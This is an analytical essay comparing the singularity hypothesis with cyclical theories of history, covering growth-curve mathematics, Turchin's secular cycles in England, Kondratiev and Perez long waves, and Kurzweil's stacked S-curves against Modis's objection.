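# The singularity hypothesis and the cyclical view of history: is technological change accelerating towards a break?

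## What the singularity hypothesis claims, and how growth curves differ

The singularity hypothesis is the claim that technological progress feeds on itself and will bring a change of pace unprecedented in human history. Better tools make it easier to build still better tools, so each round of improvement comes sooner, or goes further, than the one before. In cyclical accounts of history, by contrast, population, wealth and technology rise, slow down, fall and rise again, and a period of rapid change such as the present one is the steep part of a wave. Historians, economists, physicists and computer scientists have all joined the debate, but they use different data and often mean different things by the same word.

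The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a quantity becomes infinite or stops being well defined. In *John von Neumann*, an obituary of the mathematician, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about accelerating progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race".

### Three meanings of one word

In *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010), Sandberg found nine meanings of "technological singularity" in use and sorted most of the discussion into three groups. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, had described much the same three groups as rival schools in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

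One group means accelerating change by "singularity". Its best-known advocate, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, defined the Singularity in *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of his book on the subject, as a future period in which technology changes so fast and so deeply that it irreversibly transforms human life. Kurzweil expects this because of what he calls the law of accelerating returns. He thinks that the acceleration follows smooth curves and that forecasters can therefore extend the curves to predict dates.

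A second group uses "singularity" to mean a horizon beyond which prediction fails. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vinge (1993) argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that people would soon create intelligence greater than their own, through AI, computer networks, brain–computer interfaces or biology, and that at that point "our models must be discarded". He considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity, so fast progress alone would not qualify. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

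The third meaning refers to a mechanism. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion".

These ideas overlap (Vinge quotes Good at length), but the bold versions of them conflict, as Yudkowsky pointed out. A forecast that extends Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power on chips, to 2099 assumes that the same curve continues after machines have surpassed human intelligence. On Vinge's view nobody could know that, and on Good's view progress would outpace the old curve. Long series of historical data are evidence about accelerating change, but Sandberg thinks they can probably neither support nor refute the other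 two ideas. He also records a usage nearly opposite to Kurzweil's, in which the singularity is the midpoint of an S-curve, when change is fastest and begins to slow.

### The strong claim and the modest one

The strong form of the hypothesis is that change runs away, which literally means that some quantity reaches infinity by a definite date. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, defines a "strong" singularity as machine intelligence approaching infinity in finite time, and a "weak" one as machine intelligence merely exceeding human intelligence. Kendiukhov accepts, though, that no real system reaches infinity, and uses the idea to mark a change of regime. Kurzweil wrote that growth rates would still be finite, but so high that the curve would look vertical.

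Economists mostly test a milder claim. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, defines explosive growth as growth an order of magnitude faster than is typical in today's frontier economies, and gives about even odds of widespread automation followed by such growth by 2100. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) treats infinite output as physically impossible but allows that full automation could raise output growth towards 20–30% a year, the historical pace of growth in computing power. In one scenario in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), output growth rises from about 2% a year to 18%. The world economy doubles every 35 years at 2% growth, in a little over four years at 18%, and in under three at 30%.

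The two claims are easy to confuse, but arguments about one often don't affect the other. An economy whose growth rate jumped from 2% to 20% and stayed there would satisfy the modest claim without ever becoming infinite. The fact that nothing physical becomes infinite is therefore no objection to the modest claim.

### Four shapes of growth

Most of the quantitative argument uses four growth patterns. In the table, y is the quantity being measured (people, output, computations per dollar), t is time and s sets the speed.

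| Pattern | Equation | Percentage growth rate | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | dy/dt = s·y | constant at s | every doubling takes the same time |
| Hyperbolic | dy/dt = s·y^(1+B), with B above 0 | s·y^B, rising with size | doublings get shorter; infinite at a finite date |
| Logistic (S-curve) | dy/dt = s·y·(1 − y/K) | s·(1 − y/K), falling with size | nearly exponential at first, steepest at K/2, flat at the ceiling K |
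| Cycle around a trend | ln y = ln(trend) + a·sin(2πt/P) | the trend's rate plus a regular swing | waves of length P and height a on a rising line |

The exponent B, the scale effect, measures how strongly the growth rate rises with size. Setting B to zero turns the hyperbolic equation into the exponential one. Any positive B, however small, produces a finite-time singularity, the date at which the equation gives an infinite value. From a starting size y₀, that date is 1/(s·B·y₀^B) years away. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula, with different letters, for software that improves itself.

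Two quantities can both start at 1 and double in the first 20 years, then grow differently. The first grows exponentially, at about 3.5% a year, so every doubling takes 20 years. The second has B = 1, which means its percentage growth rate is proportional to its size. Each time it doubles, that rate doubles too and the next doubling takes half as long, so its first three doublings take 20, 10 and 5 years.

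| Size reached | Exponential, year | Hyperbolic (B = 1), year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 40 | 30 |
| 8 | 60 | 35 |
| 16 | 80 | 37.5 |
| 1,024 | 200 | 39.96 |
| about 1 million | 400 | 39.99996 |

The total in the right-hand column never exceeds 40 years, however many doublings one adds, because 20 + 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on adds up to 40. The curve is y = 40/(40 − t), and its singularity is at year 40. With a smaller B, the doubling times shrink more slowly and the singularity comes later, after about 68 years for B = 0.5 and about 300 years for B = 0.1.

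The exponential growth in the left-hand column has no such date, because an exponential is finite at every date. It also has no moment at which it takes off, since every stretch of the curve is a scaled copy of every other stretch. The most common mistake in popular accounts is to treat exponential growth as if it led to a singularity, or at least had a take-off point. Kurzweil writes of the "knee of the curve", the stage at which a trend becomes noticeable and then explosive, but the apparent knee moves when someone redraws the graph with a different vertical axis. In his own parable, lily pads double every few days and go from under 1% of a lake to all of it in seven doublings. The last weeks seem dramatic because the lake is finite, not because the pads' growth rate changes.

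The two curves are harder to tell apart than they look in the table. In year 10 the exponential stands at 1.41 and the hyperbola at 1.33, and in year 20 they meet at 2. Someone with only those two decades of data and ordinary measurement error could fit either curve.

Faster-than-exponential growth also does not have to end in a singularity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) works through the cases between exponential growth and a singularity. In the simplest, the growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of size. In the example, doublings would take 20 years, then 10, then 6.7, then 5, each being 20 years divided by its place in the sequence. The doubling times shrink towards zero, but their sum has no limit: ten doublings take about 59 years and a thousand take about 150. The result is a double exponential, an exponential whose exponent grows exponentially. Ord notes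 that Kurzweil thought this pattern more plausible than a true singularity because he could not see how a finite world would yield infinite knowledge. So a growth rate that rises from year to year is evidence of acceleration, but it is not enough to predict a date for a singularity.

One argument against purely exponential growth is that it needs B to be exactly zero, which economists call a knife-edge case and which seems an odd coincidence. Ord replies that this is a coincidence only if we assume that growth follows a power of size. Other functions leave more room for growth between exponential and runaway, though he concedes that the room is narrow as long as the feedback is continuous.

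Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. He and others think the model must stop working before the date when its curve reaches infinity. Sandberg compares this infinity to the singularities in theories of gravity, which mark the limits of those theories without making them useless elsewhere. A hyperbola might describe a process well across a huge range of sizes and then fail at the largest sizes.

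A logistic curve flattens as it nears a ceiling, but at 1% of that ceiling it still grows at 99% of its initial proportional rate, so early data give almost no information about where the ceiling is. Almost everyone agrees that material growth has a ceiling. Sandberg observes that even a civilisation spreading through space at the speed of light gains volume only with the cube of time, which any exponential eventually outruns. Limits on knowledge are much less clear. The existence of a ceiling does little to settle the dispute, since a ceiling a thousand times above the present level would be compatible with the modest claim.

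### Cycles on a rising trend

Cycles and progress can occur together, as in the fourth row of the table, though people often present them as alternatives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the trend of an agrarian population rises 0.1% a year while a 250-year cycle pushes the population about 30% above and below that trend. The population then shrinks for nearly half of every cycle, at up to 0.65% a year, and anyone living through the decline would see collapse. Yet each peak is 28% higher than the last. The same cycle could also be added to a hyperbolic, flat or logistic trend instead of an exponential one.

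Heylighen (2007), in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, accepts this compatibility but doubts that modern cycles are regular. Innovations would arrive at fixed intervals only if each appeared after the previous one had finished spreading, and some spread much faster than others. Mobile phones, for example, spread faster than the web in most of the world, although the two appeared at about the same time. He finds regular periods more believable for earlier centuries, when there were fewer competing inventions.

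The disagreement is therefore about whether the growth rate rises, holds steady or falls once the waves are averaged out. The singularity hypothesis requires it to rise or jump. In the stronger cyclical accounts, the trend itself rises and falls, and today's growth is part of an upswing longer than living memory. Short records cannot settle the question. With a constant 2% trend and a 50-year wave that carries output 10% above and below it, the annual growth rate climbs from about 0.7% to 3.3% in the 25 years between its low and its high. An economist who had data for only those 25 years would see the growth rate more than quadruple and might well fit a hyperbola to the data.

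### What would count as a break

The test for a break has to be the growth rate, because a steadily growing world sets records for output and technology all the time. A reasonable standard is that the world as a whole grows faster than in any earlier sustained period, and does so through at least one or two doublings, long enough to exclude a recovery from war or an investment boom. Growth at ten times today's rate would easily be fast enough. Fast growth in one country or industry would not meet the standard, because a poor country catching up with rich ones can grow at rates the whole world has never reached.

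Such a break would bring unprecedented growth rates, but it may not be the first of its kind. The economist Robin Hanson, whose work Sandberg summarises, found that the moves from hunting to farming and from farming to industry each multiplied the growth rate about a hundredfold.

Forecasts of a break give different dates depending on the measure used. Heylighen collects four of them. Vinge predicted 2005 to 2030, based on machine intelligence, and Kurzweil predicted 2045, based on technological trends. Series for population, output and share prices point to 2052, give or take ten years, while a curve that Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted in 1960 to world population points to 2026.

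Population has the longest record, with estimates going back to 10,000 BCE, but it no longer tracks technology. Since about 1970 it has fallen below the hyperbola that fitted it before. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) examines this departure. Families chose to have fewer children while technology kept improving. Heylighen suggests that the feedback moved from the number of people to their health and education, but this cannot be tested by counting people.

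Gross world product (GWP), the value of all goods and services the world produces in a year, avoids that problem for recent decades, but nobody recorded it for most of history. Scholars estimate early output largely by multiplying population by an assumed income close to subsistence, so the ancient part of a GWP series mostly repeats the population series. Fitting a curve to both series therefore doesn't provide two independent pieces of evidence.

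Price-performance, such as the computation a dollar buys, is measured on real products, but it covers only one technology, and generalizing from that to overall progress is a large step. Kendiukhov used processor performance, doubling every 18 months, as a proxy for machine intelligence and calculated that a singularity was about 12 years away, but warned that the calculation was only an illustration. With measures of capability, the shape of the curve also depends on the scale, as Ord shows with chess. Computers' Elo ratings, the standard scores for players, have risen roughly in a straight line, but the same improvement is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. A measure can even reach infinity without capability becoming unlimited. The average time between a machine's errors becomes infinite when it stops making errors, though its reliability has only reached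 100%.

The last yardstick is a list of dated milestones, such as the first tools, writing and the computer, with the gaps between them as the data. Milestones reach back further than any statistics, but somebody has to choose them. Sandberg warns that recent events are better documented and seem more dramatic, and that it is easy, even unintentionally, to pick events that fit the expected curve. He cites a scheme that Gerald Hawkins based on five data points, in which each gap is a quarter as long as the one before. Its dates converge on 2053, just as the doublings above converge on year 40.

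## Cycles in history: population, political crisis and long economic waves

Averaging out the waves in the historical record requires identifying them first. Two theories do so with enough data to be checked. The theory of secular cycles covers farming societies, where population and political order rose and fell together over two or three centuries. Long-wave theory covers industrial economies, where growth speeds up and slows down every 40 to 60 years.

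### How a secular cycle works

Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population grows until food runs short. That argument alone implies that population then stays at the limit. In 1991 the sociologist Jack Goldstone added the ruling class and the state to the account. Peter Turchin, who started out as an ecologist studying animal populations, and the historian Sergey Nefedov developed it into a general theory of agrarian states in *Secular Cycles* (2009).

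A cycle begins with few people and plenty of land. Wages are high, families grow, and the state is strong and mostly at peace. As the population approaches what the land can feed, plots shrink, food prices and rents rise, and wages fall. Landowners benefit because they sell grain, let land and hire cheap labour, so the upper class grows in number. There are then far more nobles, gentry and graduates than there are estates and offices to support them, which Turchin and Nefedov call elite overproduction. Meanwhile, the state has more people to pay, and its revenue buys less. When its money runs out, rival elite factions fight for control of the state, some of them recruiting the poor, and war, famine and disease cut the population.

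Peasants are scarce again and could prosper, but the next cycle is delayed because elites survive famine and plague better than peasants do and keep fighting until their own numbers have fallen too. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Book Review* (2019), puts this depression at 100 to 150 years, after about a hundred years of expansion and fifty of squeeze. Without the delay, population would recover as soon as land became free and would fluctuate only slightly around the Malthusian limit.

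### England from 1485 to 1730

The third chapter of the book, *Early Modern England*, follows one cycle from the first Tudor king to the early Hanoverians. England's population grew from about 2.8 million in 1541 to 5.3 million in the 1640s. The share of labourers with no land beyond a cottage garden rose from 11% before 1560 to 40% after 1620. Between 1500 and 1640, real wages fell by more than 40% and grain prices rose almost eightfold, while the price of manufactures about tripled. Silver from the Americas also pushed prices up, but extra silver alone should have raised all prices roughly alike. The much steeper rise in food prices therefore points to population growth.

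After 1580 rents rose faster than prices, which enriched landowners at their tenants' expense. The Crown had also seized the monasteries' land in the 1530s and sold much of it to the gentry. Between 1540 and 1640 the number of elite families roughly tripled, from 6,300 to 18,500, while the population grew by about 80%. Competition for places followed. The number of attorneys enrolled in the Court of Common Pleas rose from 342 in 1578 to 1,383 in 1633, and the number of duels and challenges mentioned in letters and newsletters rose from 5 in the 1580s to 39 in the 1610s. Oxford enrolments peaked around 1640 and had fallen back to their pre-1600 level by the 1750s, so the general spread of education does not fully explain the peak.

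Royal revenue lost two thirds of its purchasing power in the second half of the sixteenth century. The Crown's debt rose from £400,000 in 1603 to £900,000 in 1618 and had passed £1 million by the 1630s, with interest larger than ordinary revenue. Pensions, many of them for courtiers, took about a quarter of the Crown's cash income in 1626. The state was so weakened that it collapsed after a small war with Scotland in 1639–40. The civil wars began in 1642, and according to the chapter, they and the disorder that followed killed about a tenth of the male population.

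England's population fell by only 7% in the crisis, from 5.4 million in the 1650s to 5 million in the 1680s, much less than the theory predicts. *Early Modern England* attributes this to better farming. Wheat yields stayed near 8 bushels an acre into the 1580s and reached about 15 by 1700. In the 1580s farmers kept back about 2 bushels an acre for seed, and the chapter equates each of the remaining 6 with food for a million people, which gives a ceiling of 6 million. The same rule gives a ceiling of 13 million for 1700. The population was therefore about two thirds of the ceiling in 1590 and about two fifths in 1700. The cycle appears in this ratio, which the chapter calls population pressure, but not in the population itself. The ratio is more than a device for saving the theory, because it closely tracks the fall and rise of real wages, while the raw population figures do not.

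The earlier cycle, from 1150 to 1485, did include a collapse. *Medieval England*, the preceding chapter, puts the population near 6 million in 1300 (other historians say 4.25 million) and at 2 to 2.5 million in the mid-fifteenth century. Real wages were lowest in the 1310s, and the population was already falling slightly before 1348. But most of the fall came with the Black Death, which Turchin and Nefedov class as an external shock. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) also finds that population swings caused by plague heavily influenced English real wages between 1250 and 1870. So a new disease caused most of the deaths in the earlier cycle, while better harvests prevented a collapse in the later one. The evidence is much stronger for the steps before collapse, from crowding to low wages, surplus elites and a bankrupt state.

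### Turchin's case against "cyclical history"

Turchin is scornful of most theories of historical cycles. In *Cliodynamics is Not "Cyclical History"* (2020) he complains that they rarely specify a mechanism and almost never include a mathematical model. He says their proponents stretch or trim the record to fit the cycle, which he calls "Procrustean" forcing, and don't test their cycles on independently gathered data. He thinks cliodynamics, his name for the mathematical study of history, avoids these faults.

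He makes a good case for the mechanism. Each step of the secular cycle links measurable quantities, and the English record could have contradicted it, for instance if elite numbers had fallen before 1640.

It is harder to judge whether the theory has been tested independently. Turchin's main example in *Why Theory Is Important* is the United States. He concedes that the country has been through only one and a half cycles, but he had derived his predictions from other societies and published them in 2009, before testing them on American data from 1780 to 2010. Since the theory was not built on American history, the result is some evidence for it, though weaker than a successful forecast would be. The events had already happened, and Turchin first had to extend the theory to industrial societies, where surplus labour takes over the role of scarce land. Homicide also did not follow the expected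 pattern in the 1990s, falling while the pressures he measures kept rising. Turchin suggests that a fourfold rise in imprisonment may explain this, and says that homicide was never one of the theory's drivers. Both points are reasonable, but they show how data that do not fit the theory can end up excluded from the test.

Alexander also questioned the choice of data. For Rome, the book relies on series such as lead pollution in Greenland ice, which has four peaks, matching the four cycles. He looked up several other Roman indicators and found the four peaks in none of them. Turchin answers that researchers have to use theory to choose their variables, because anyone who searches thousands of series will find patterns by accident. That reply rules out the more arbitrary checks in a later review by Alexander, such as the dollar–sterling exchange rate, but it doesn't settle which proxy for instability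 or prosperity to use when several plausible ones disagree.

*Application of Mathematical Models to English Secular Cycles* also moves the dates, proposing 1070–1485 instead of 1150–1485 for the medieval cycle and 1485–1690 instead of 1485–1730 for the next. One cycle is then 415 years long and the other 205. According to Alexander, the book also accepts cycles of about a century in North Africa, where rulers with many wives and concubines produced surplus elites faster, and allows invasions or climate to stretch, compress or cancel a cycle. These allowances are historically sensible, but they weaken the claim that the cycles are regular. A randomly wandering series also alternates between good and bad centuries, whereas a true cycle would be evenly spaced. The lengths here range from about 100 to 415 years, so the evidence for a regular period is considerably weaker than the evidence for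 the mechanism.

### The ceiling and what lifted it

Turchin and Nefedov's theory explains what happens when the food supply is limited. *Early Modern England* identifies the rise in that limit as the most important factor outside the theory's core variables. In *The Race Between Population and Technology*, Crafts and Mills estimate how large this factor was. Before 1760, the English population could grow by 0.4% a year without pushing real wages down, and afterwards by 1.5%. A population doubles in about 174 years at the first rate and in about 47 at the second.

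*Introduction. The Cyclical Dynamics as Associated with Economic Development* makes a similar distinction between pre-industrial and industrial economies. Before industry, secular cycles were almost the only regular fluctuation in economic life, while the later economy expanded through steady investment and innovation. Secular cycles are therefore poor evidence that technological growth must turn down today. To make that case, one would have to identify a new limit on growth, perhaps in energy, and show that technology will not raise that limit too.

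Within the large cycle, Turchin and Nefedov also find that civil violence rises and falls every 40 to 60 years. Turchin models this as an epidemic. Radicals convert the inexperienced until enough people are tired of fighting, and once those people die, the next generation has to learn the same lesson. Long economic waves last about as long, but they concern prices and output, and economists explain them differently.

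### Long waves from Kondratiev to Perez

In the 1920s the Russian economist Nikolai Kondratiev studied prices, interest rates, trade and the output of coal and pig iron, mainly in England, France and the United States. He fitted a trend to each series, subtracted it, and smoothed the remainder with a nine-year moving average to remove ordinary business cycles. The smoothed series rose and fell in cycles of about 50 years. For output, the falling phase usually meant slower growth and rarely a decline.

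Kondratiev noticed that important inventions are especially common during the slow phase and come into wide use in the next upswing. In 1939 the Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter built on this observation to explain the waves. He argued that innovations arrive in clusters. A few entrepreneurs succeed with a new technology, many others imitate them, and investment surges. Competition then reduces profits, and growth stays slow until another cluster arrives.

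The table gives the usual dates. The growth rates are averages for the world economy from *A Spectral Analysis of World GDP Dynamics* (Korotayev and Tsirel, 2010), whose phases begin and end in slightly different years.

| Wave | Faster phase | Slower phase | Leading industries | World growth per year, faster and slower phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1790 to 1810–17 | to 1844–51 | cotton, canals | no figure; 0.88% |
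| 2 | 1844–51 to 1870–75 | to 1890–96 | railways, steel | 1.26%; 1.68% |
| 3 | 1890–96 to 1914–20 | to 1939–50 | electricity, chemicals | 2.57%; 1.50% |
| 4 | 1939–50 to 1968–74 | to 1984–91 | oil, cars | 4.84%; 3.05% |
| 5 | 1984–91 to 2008–10 (tentative) | not yet known | computers, telecommunications | 3.49%; no figure |

The economist Carlota Perez gave the theory its best-known modern form in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002). In her account, each revolution begins with an installation period of two or three decades, when investors pour money into the new technology, build far more than anyone yet needs, and bid up shares until they crash. Governments and firms then adapt their rules and habits, and the technology spreads through the whole economy in a deployment period. She dates the five revolutions from Arkwright's cotton mill in 1771, Stephenson's *Rocket*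 locomotive in 1829, Carnegie's steelworks in 1875, the Model T in 1908 and Intel's microprocessor in 1971. The crashes include the canal panic of 1793, the railway panic of 1847, the slump of 1893, the crash of 1929 and the collapse of internet shares in 2000.

Perez's revolutions are distinct from the waves in the table. Four of the five begin a little under two decades before the matching upswing, and the other, her fourth, the age of the car, begins nearly four decades before. The gaps between her starting dates are 58, 46, 33 and 63 years. She describes the life of a technology, and whether world output rises and falls with it is a separate, statistical question.

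### Do the waves exist?

Critics have attacked Kondratiev's method since the 1940s. The economist George Garvy complained in 1943 that Kondratiev never made clear what his trend lines represented, and some of them were elaborate curves. The choice of trend line matters because the wave is what remains after subtracting the trend from the data. Subtracting a badly chosen curve and smoothing the remainder can produce waves in a series that has none.

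Korotayev and Tsirel ran one of the more careful tests for long waves, using yearly growth in world output from 1871 to 2007. They used spectral analysis, which treats a series as a sum of regular waves of different lengths and measures how much of the variation each contributes. They then compared each peak in the spectrum with what chance would produce in a series where each year tends to resemble the last. A wave of 52 to 53 years appeared in the raw data, but it accounted for only about 5% of the variation and did not stand out from chance. Averaging out the two world wars did not change this.

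Next they replaced every year from 1914 to 1946 with a constant. The long wave now had a significance level of 6–7%, just missing the usual 5% threshold. They also found a wave of about 17 years, a third the length of the long one, and took it to be part of the same movement. Counting both together brought the figure to 4–5%, so they concluded that the data support Kondratiev.

This support is weak. The edited series replaces 33 of its 137 years, including the Great Depression, the event long-wave theorists most want to explain. The result crosses the threshold only after several versions of the series and one additional assumption. Korotayev and Tsirel also acknowledge that the record covers fewer than three cycles. More relevant to acceleration, a general rise in the growth rate over the period explains about 25% of the variation in their edited data, while the long wave and the accompanying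 17-year cycle explain about 20%.

Other tests have given conflicting results. Rainer Metz reported long waves in European and world production in 1992 and later withdrew the finding. In *Do Kondratieff waves exist?*, Metz (2011) wrote that the methods for showing that such swings are regular cycles were still highly controversial. *Cliometrics of Economic Cycles in France* contains a more radical objection, that spectral analysis can neither prove nor refute such cycles, because the series are too short and the method assumes a regularity that nobody has verified.

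Gallegati, in *Wavelet Estimation of Kondratieff Waves*, tried to get around these problems with wavelets, short wave shapes that can be fitted to each part of a series separately. The method does not assume a fixed period or require leaving out the war years. He looked at movements lasting 32 to 64 years and found waves of irregular length and size in both prices and world output. But a filter that keeps only movements of that length will produce something wave-like from almost any long series, even a random one, so the method is better for dating waves than for showing that they exist.

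The waves are also hard to date. Gallegati finds that output peaked in 1902 and 1964, and prices in 1873, 1920, 1951 and 1988. Because the two peak at different times, Kondratiev's price series, his strongest evidence, cannot be used as a proxy for waves in output. Gallegati calls the match with Korotayev and Tsirel's chronology striking, but starts the fourth wave's slow phase in 1964, whereas they continue the fast phase until 1973.

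Before 1870 the world pattern is reversed, with slower growth in the second wave's supposed upswing than in its downswing, as the table shows. Korotayev and Tsirel attribute this to China, then the largest economy, which collapsed during the Taiping Rebellion and the famines and epidemics around it. Western growth alone fits the theory, at 2.45% in the upswing and 2.16% in the downswing. The explanation is plausible, and it means that a crisis of the old agrarian kind was large enough to mask an industrial wave in the world figures. More recently, the source of the waves seems to have moved. Korotayev, Bilyuga and Shishkina (2020), in *Which Countries Generate Kondratieff Waves in Global GDP Growth Rate Dynamics*, conclude that developing countries now generate them. This is hard to reconcile with Schumpeter's mechanism, in which the economies that invent new technologies should lead.

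### Bigger waves, and where AI fits

Neither Schumpeter's clusters nor Perez's sequence implies anything about whether each wave should be larger than the last, and the growth rates in the table don't settle the question. The world economy grew faster in the fourth wave's slow phase (3.05%) than in the third wave's fast phase (2.57%), which looks like an underlying acceleration, but growth in the fifth wave's fast phase was well below that in the fourth's. Someone who accepts every date in the table could still expect the sixth wave to dwarf the others, as a believer in the singularity might, or expect another 3% or 4%, as a sceptic might.

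The theory has also been an imprecise guide to the near future. Writing during the financial crisis, Korotayev and Tsirel could not tell whether it was the start of the fifth wave's long decline or a pause before a new upswing that would peak in 2018–2020. They also thought the information age was close to exhausting its capacity for fast growth, and the writers they cite on a sixth wave expected nanotechnology and biotechnology to lead it.

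Perez has described AI as a further development of the information revolution that began in 1971. On this reading, the AI investment boom belongs to the deployment period, when speculation should already have given way to steadier investment. Alternatively, AI may be starting a sixth wave, with the boom as its installation period. The sharp fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 would then look like the crash that separates installation from deployment.

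The timing is wrong for that, though. In Perez's five cases the crash came 18 to 29 years after the revolution began. Counting back from 2026 puts the start of an AI wave between 1997 and 2008, before neural networks began winning image-recognition contests in 2012 and long before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Either this wave is moving much faster than the earlier ones or the fall is an ordinary market correction. Even a full crash would be little evidence of how far the technology will reach, since railways kept spreading after 1847 and the internet after 2000.

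## How successive S-curves can add up to faster growth

Long-wave theory leaves open whether each wave of technology should lift the economy further than the last. Ray Kurzweil also thinks that technologies follow one another in waves, but under his law of accelerating returns, each wave in computing and related fields goes further and arrives sooner. He accepts the sceptics' main observation, that every particular technology eventually reaches a limit, and still concludes that growth accelerates.

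### The law of accelerating returns

In *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, Kurzweil describes the life of each technology as an S-curve, which levels off as the method exhausts its potential. As the curve flattens, research money moves to possible replacements, one of which is usually already selling in a niche. That replacement takes over and begins its own S-curve where the old one stopped.

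Computing is Kurzweil's main example. In an essay in *celebrating* (2020), a collection for the fifteenth anniversary of his book on the singularity, he counts five technologies: electromechanical calculators, computers built from relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the fifth. During the 1950s engineers kept making vacuum tubes smaller, until they couldn't shrink them further and still hold a vacuum. By about 1960 transistors, which need no vacuum, had a strong market in portable radios and were ready to replace tubes. Kurzweil expected the sixth technology to be massively parallel circuits built in three dimensions, because transistors on a flat chip would eventually be only a few atoms wide.

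A succession of S-curves explains why growth continues, but not why it should speed up. Kurzweil gives two reasons for the acceleration. The first is that tools improve. Engineers drew the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, but later engineers had computers to work out much of the next design. The second is that a technology attracts more spending on its improvement as it becomes more cost-effective. By his figures, the amount of computation a dollar buys doubled every three years at the start of the twentieth century, every two years around 1950 and about every year by the end of the century.

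He also assumes that improvements multiply. One of his examples, from the mathematician Martin Grötschel, is a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003. Processors had become about 1,000 times faster and algorithms about 43,000 times better, which multiplies to a speedup of about 43 million, compared with 44,000 if the gains had only added.

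### The arithmetic of stacking

Whether growth speeds up across successive S-curves depends on how much higher each new ceiling is and how long the gap is before technology reaches it. In these hypothetical cases, the first technology is at its ceiling in year 0, and each successor reaches its ceiling by the end of its gap.

| Each new ceiling | Gaps in years | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|
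| 10 times the last | 10, 10, 10 … | exponential, about 26% a year |
| 10 times the last | 10, 5, 2.5 … | hyperbolic, infinite at year 20 |
| 10 times the last | 10, 20, 40 … | slowing, from 26% a year to 12% and then 6% |
| 10 times the last, then 3.2 times, then 1.8 times … | 10, 10, 10 … | slowing, and never above 100 times the start |
| higher by the same amount each time | 10, 10, 10 … | a straight line |

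The second row behaves like the earlier example of hyperbolic growth, but with its singularity at year 20 instead of year 40. Growth becomes twice as fast each time the total rises tenfold, which corresponds to a scale effect B of about 0.3 in the hyperbolic equation. The wait for the tenth successor would be a week, and the wait for the twentieth about ten minutes. Nobody could design a new technology and build the factories for it in that time, so the sequence must end before year 20. But the total would already have grown ten-billionfold when the tenth successor arrived.

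Kurzweil himself thinks the rate of such technological shifts doubles every decade, so the gap between them halves every ten years rather than with each new curve. The total then follows the double exponential that Ord describes, which doesn't reach infinity at any finite date. He concludes that the twenty-first century will see roughly a thousand times as much technological change as the twentieth. This figure only restates his assumption, since a rate that doubles every decade grows 1,024-fold in a century.

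In the fourth row, a new technology arrives every decade and outperforms the last, yet total performance levels off because each multiple is only the square root of the one before. This is awkward for Kurzweil, because it means that an unbroken record of successors is weak evidence for acceleration. Anyone arguing from a series of S-curves also has to measure the size of each gain and the time between them.

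### Why an early S-curve looks exponential

Measuring the ceiling of the latest curve is the hard part. Let y be a logistic quantity with ceiling K, and let E be the exponential that it follows at the start. Then

y = E · (1 − y/K).

The percentage by which the logistic falls below the exponential equals the percentage of its ceiling that it has reached. At 10% of the ceiling it is 10% below the exponential, and at the midpoint it is half as high.

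Suppose two technologies both stand at 5 on some scale, one with a ceiling of 100 and the other with a ceiling of 1,000. The first is 5% below the exponential curve it started on, and the second is 0.5% below. A measurement with a 10% error is too imprecise to distinguish them, although one has 20-fold growth left and the other 200-fold. Even the midpoint of an S-curve is easy to miss, because the technology is then only one doubling below the exponential, which is a small dip on a logarithmic chart that covers a millionfold rise.

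Forecasters can predict a plateau too early or too late. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander collects cases of the first error. Official energy forecasters, for instance, repeatedly expected the growth of solar power to level off, but it continued. He grants that every exponential must flatten eventually, but he objects when people assume it will do so just when they happen to be looking.

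### Modis's objection

Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, thinks Kurzweil has mistaken the early parts of S-curves for exponentials. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) also estimates how much growth is left. He reasons that people can clearly tell the two curves apart once the exponential is 15% above the S-curve, which happens when the S-curve reaches about 13% of its ceiling. A trend at that point has roughly sevenfold growth to come. He takes Kurzweil's "knee" to be the point where a trend begins to affect society seriously. In his examples, the knee comes at 7% of the ceiling for cumulative US oil production, 8% for world population and about 12% for the number of transistors on a chip. That allows at most 14-fold growth from the knee, which he considers too little to be alarming.

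The first calculation supports a weaker conclusion than Modis draws. If nobody can yet see a bend, the trend is probably below 13% of its ceiling, so at least sevenfold growth remains, and it could just as well be 7,000-fold. The second calculation relies on oil and population, whose curves had already bent, and on transistor counts, for which Modis imposed the ceiling himself.

His forecasts from around that time turned out too low. He expected the number of transistors per chip to grow at most another eightfold. The Poulson processor, which he cites as a sign of slowing, had 3.1 billion transistors. Apple's M3 Max had 92 billion in 2023, about 30 times as many, though it is a different kind of chip, with graphics built in. He also thought the internet boom was over for the time being, and expected use outside the United States and Europe to level off at 33% of the population, with a further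 wave only after a long pause. By 2024 about two thirds of the world's people were online. A new rise also followed his oil curve, as horizontal drilling and fracking more than doubled annual US output between 2008 and 2023, taking it past its 1970 peak.

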